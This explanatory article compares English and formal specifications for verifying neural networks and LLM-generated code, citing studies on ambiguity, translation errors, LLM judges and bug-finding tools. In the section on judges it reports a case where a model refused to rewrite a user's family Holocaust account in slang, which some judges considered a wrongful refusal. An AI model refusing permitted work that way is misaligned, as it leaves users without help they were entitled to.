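Plain English can have a fixed meaning, as in "Both inputs are at least 0.4 and at most 0.6, and Y is greater than zero." Symbolic notation doesn't guarantee one, since people could read the output constraints in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB as describing either the safe outputs or the violations. VNN-LIB specifications are text, but a specification can also be a set of points, such as a region of sentence embeddings, or a set of nodes and edges, such as a graph of prompts.

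Most English requirements do leave something open, often where the writer didn't notice:

- Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4].
- Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, quote an instruction to a robot: "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1.
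- Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model repeatedly translate a temperature range for the fluid in a dialysis machine, from 33 to 40°C. The translations disagreed about whether the two end points belong to the range.

### Why a proof needs a fixed condition

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) states that verifiers "do not prove vague intentions; they prove explicit claims". Such a claim has the form "for every x in S, P(x)". If nobody has settled whether some x belongs to S, or whether P holds for it, there may be no fact for the proof to establish.

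Some ambiguities don't have to be resolved first, because one reading implies the others. A machine that provably keeps the fluid above 33 and below 40°C meets the requirement whether or not the end points are allowed. A robot that stays away from AP2 until it has reached AP1 also satisfies both readings of its instruction. But no output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] satisfies both readings of "remove duplicates", so someone has to choose between them.

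The argument also doesn't determine who or what sets the condition. A language model could set it by translating the English specification, or another network could set it by judging each case.

### From a sentence about a beak to a query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, start from requirements such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The beak is in a different place in every photograph, so a fixed list of pixels cannot express this. Their program writes a separate query for each photograph:

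1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude".
2. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a description in words, draws a box around the beak.
3. The user approves the box or rejects it. A rejection ends the process with the answer "unknown".
4. A program writes the query and passes it to an ordinary verifier.

The resulting condition is

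for every x′ in B(x, box), N(x′) = N(x),

where x is the photograph, N is the classifier, and B(x, box) contains the images obtained by masking the box.

This condition settles several points that the sentence left open, but it drops the sentence's clear requirement that the answer be correct. Like any local robustness property, the formula requires only that the answer stay the same. The bird classifier in the experiments is right about 75 percent of the time, so users should check the original answer first.

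The box is a rectangle, so it also covers some of the background. "Occluded" could mean covered by a grey patch, a leaf, or any pixels at all. The instructions to the language model list nine operations on images, including removing an object and adding noise, but not occluding an object, so the model has to pick the closest operation. If masking means painting the box a single fixed colour, there is only one image to check, so running the classifier once is enough and no verifier is needed.

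Elboher and colleagues tested two language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which extracted the right object in 85 to 98 percent of cases and the right operation in 95 to 100 percent. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder, and the best single configuration succeeded in 55 percent of cases. At least one configuration succeeded in 83 percent, but reaching that figure in practice would require someone to pick the right box from several. For a table of loan applicants, where "age" is a column, the location was always correct.

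### What the proof is worth when the translation is wrong

Suppose the detector draws its box around the tail instead of the beak. The verifier may then correctly prove that hiding the tail never changes the answer, but this provides no evidence about the beak. Elboher and colleagues write that their interface does not sacrifice soundness or completeness, which is true only of the steps after the query has been produced.

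A proof of the query establishes the requirement if the query covers every case that the requirement covers and is at least as strict about the output. Some errors in the query are therefore safe. If the pixels in the box may take any value, a box that is too large still includes every image with a hidden beak, although the query becomes harder and more likely to fail. A box that cuts off the tip of the beak is unsafe because it misses some of those images. In another example from the paper, a rule about applicants "younger than 50" becomes a constraint that allows ages up to and including 50, which is a safe error.

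A user who looks at a counterexample can see that the beak is still visible, but a proof has no picture to inspect. The approval step is therefore essential, but it doesn't scale well. For 10,000 photographs, someone would have to check 10,000 boxes and, at the best measured accuracy, reject about 4,500 of them.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar process for ordinary software, in which language models translate a program and its requirements into a verifier's language. Because nobody has proved all the translations correct, the paper calls this "formal program reasoning" and advises against calling it end-to-end formal verification, a caution that also applies to the bird classifier.

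### Concepts judged by another network

An earlier approach skips the translation into pixels and lets one network supply the meaning of words used about another. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, define a language called Conspec, in which an author can write

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

This means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the picture than ears.

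CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, scores how strongly a concept is present in a picture. It turns pictures and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and places a picture close to its caption. The strength of "wheels" in a picture is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the average embedding of several captions that mention wheels. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. "Wheels > ears" is therefore either true or false for every picture.

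To apply this to a separate classifier, Mangal and colleagues learned a linear map, plus a constant, from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's. Let z be a mapped embedding, and let w and e be the directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. A counterexample is a point that the classifier calls a truck although

z · e > z · w.

The length of z would appear on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels and leaves a linear inequality. The classifier's last layer is linear too, so a solver can settle the query in seconds. The proof doesn't have to cover the many layers that produce the embedding.

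The properties held only in small regions of the embedding space, some of which contained a single point. The map between the networks was also imperfect. CLIP recognised a plane in one photograph directly from the image, but its mapped embedding was classified as a ship. A proof in Conspec is therefore about how CLIP represents wheels, as approximated by the map. On test photographs of trucks, most of the expected comparisons held with high probability, but those involving the concept "text" did not.

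### Judges that are precise and perhaps wrong

A classifier or language model used as an oracle gives the specification a definite meaning in the same way. If its weights, instructions and settings are fixed and it runs without randomness, it gives one verdict on each response. BEAVER's bounds on toxicity, for example, hold exactly for its classifier's verdicts, whether or not people would agree with them.

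Judges can disagree considerably about whether a response complies with the same English specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three language models whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a long English document about how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent, and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

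Many of the disagreements were about what the document means. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements. Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the document's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini approved of the refusal because an assistant may push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude disagreed because the document allows users to have their own text transformed.

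A certificate would depend on the choice of judge, since 52 percent of the responses pass with Claude as the judge and 64 percent with o3. The scenarios deliberately put values in conflict, so judges would probably disagree less on ordinary requests. Newer judges may also agree more often, though they could be making the same mistakes.

*Position* (2026), which argues for exact checkers, objects that even strong learned judges accept wrong answers more often than its 1 percent limit allows. But people applying a vague rule also disagree, and a fixed judge at least gives reproducible results. An honest claim based on such a result names the judge and its version instead of certifying that a model is "not toxic".

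### English specifications without a proof

Another option is to give up the proof and let language models do the checking as well. Li and Song tried this on memory errors in C programs, such as using memory after the program has released it. Their system, NLForge, works through a program from the innermost functions outwards. For each function, a language model writes a short summary of what callers must guarantee, such as "p must not have been previously freed", and what the function does. The model then checks the function's callers against this summary.

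The next table compares NLForge, running on two language models, with two conventional verifiers on 2,786 tasks from a software verification competition.

| Tool | Bugs found | Bugs missed | Safe programs cleared | False alarms | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 1,166 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 1,290 | 230 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 1,365 | 0 | 247 |
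| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 1,263 | 0 | 301 |

Sonnet's results are impressive for a method that produces no proof. When it called a program safe, it was wrong only 0.3 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 was wrong 11 percent of the time with the same method, so this reliability has been shown only for one model on one set of programs. The competition awards one point for finding a bug and two for correctly calling a program safe, and deducts 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a missed bug. Under these rules, Sonnet would score −2,198 and CPAchecker 3,904.

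The English summaries did help the models find bugs. In a separate comparison on programs with complicated control flow, many of them from real software, Sonnet missed five bugs when it read each program in one go and none when it worked from summaries. Qwen3.5, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, went from missing 44 bugs to missing 9. But on programs with linked lists and similar structures, Sonnet's false alarms rose from 110 to 206. Li and Song recommend the method for finding bugs and deciding which to look at first, and they warn against treating its answers as proofs.

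### How well do language models write formal specifications?

Language models can now translate clear English into temporal logic well, at least for short instructions. Saha and colleagues have language models write four versions of a formula. A program then finds sequences of events that some versions allow and others forbid, language models judge which of these sequences fit the English, and the formulas are revised by the models that wrote them. This method produced the right formula for 96 percent of unambiguous robot instructions and for every unambiguous requirement in an artificial set. With ambiguous cases included, the figures were 88 and 76 percent, respectively.

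Real rules are harder to translate into formulas. For robot instructions, which average nine words, four translations by language models had the same meaning 87 percent of the time. For sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, the figure was only 25 percent. After revision, the system settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections. The researchers discarded one trivial formula and, for each of the other 106, looked at one short sequence of events that it forbids. For 89 formulas, a majority agreed that the sequence would break the law. This is a weak test, because a formula can be right about one sequence and wrong about many others.

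A translated formula can pass some quality checks without preserving the meaning of the English. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator with feedback from a verifier. It produced formulas that were satisfiable (true of at least one possible behaviour) 86 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of its formulas were equivalent to the reference formula. Some of the formulas that differed from the reference may still be reasonable readings, because several logically different formulas can fit one description, as *VeriTrans* (2026) points out.

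The lowest scores come from *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote specifications for 164 small programming problems in Rocq, the theorem prover also used in the vancomycin study. A specification passed if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that it accepts all the correct sample outputs, about 756 per problem, and could not prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. Gemini's own specifications passed 28 percent of the time, and those by DeepSeek-V3.1, the weakest model tested, passed 1.2 percent of the time.

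These figures understate how good the specifications are. When Yang and colleagues ran specifications written by human experts through the part of the test that uses correct outputs, only 30 percent passed, so Gemini as a prover was failing on specifications that were probably right. A successful proof is good evidence that a specification is right, but a failure may come from either the specification or the prover. Syntax errors were also a large part of the problem, since 22 percent of Gemini's specifications did not compile.

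Translation into a formal language can fail even when the source has a fixed meaning, as a program does. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models to turn 400 Python programs into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps. The best model produced a description that ran for only 66 percent of the programs, counting a program as a success if at least one of three samples ran.

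These last two tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones very probably write better formulas. But even a better model cannot determine which of two readings the writer of an ambiguous sentence intended.

### Checking a formula against what was meant

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so the task is to make good use of the user's attention. An easy first step is to test, as Yang and colleagues do, whether the specification accepts examples of correct outputs and rejects examples of wrong ones. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. The corrected specification also requires every common element to appear in the result.

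Repeated translation can show where the English is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, then used an SMT solver to look for states that satisfy one translation but violate another. The solver found such states for 12 requirements. Two of these set thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. After a language model reworded the 12 requirements, all the translations agreed. The new wording could still express the wrong reading, so the user has to review it.

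Hall and Eiers also translated the formulas back into English and then into formulas again. All 64 kept their meaning, but so would a formula that was wrong from the start. In another test, they planted one fault at a time in the requirements. None of the 64 faults made the set contradictory, not even one that reversed what the machine must do when the fluid is too cold. Comparing each faulty formula with the original revealed 63 of the faults, but that comparison requires a correct original. They acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a formula captures the intent.

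People find questions about concrete cases easier than formulas. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, looks for inputs on which candidate programs differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. English can also help after the formula is written. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) generate plain descriptions of the requests that a cloud access policy allows, and reject any that fit the policy too loosely. With these descriptions, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of a task rose from 39 to 93 percent.

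### What each kind of specification does best

The best argument for formal languages is that other people and programs can use the specification. A company can rerun the same query after retraining a network, or have a second verifier or an auditor check the same claim. A solver can also find conflicts that readers miss. One of the dialysis requirements was an alarm for when a pressure falls below its limit. Another required the pressure always to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Taken literally, the second requirement makes the alarm pointless. Hall and Eiers's solver found this conflict, and an engineer can now decide what the requirements were meant to say. To look for conflicts in OpenAI's English document, Zhang and colleagues had to generate more than 300,000 scenarios and study how models responded.

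English works better when a rule depends on judgement. A section of Virginia's law on emergency vehicles requires drivers to act "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". Saha and colleagues' system translated this phrase as "eventually", so a driver who gets out of the way after ten minutes satisfies that part of the formula. A time limit would be more precise, but any fixed number of seconds would be wrong on some roads. Much of what people want from a language model, such as objectivity, is similarly hard to reduce to a fixed limit. A rule in English can also apply to situations its writers did not foresee, and the people it affects can read it and object.

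A large set of requirements can be split between formal language and English. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a method that first identifies the requirements a verifier could check against a model of the system, then formalizes only those. The rest can stay in English for people or trained models to assess, as long as nobody reports them as proved.

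It makes sense to keep the English specification with its formal translation, where one exists. For the bird classifier, that means storing the sentence about the beak with the photograph, the approved box and the query. Anyone who later doubts the certificate can then check whether the box covers the beak.
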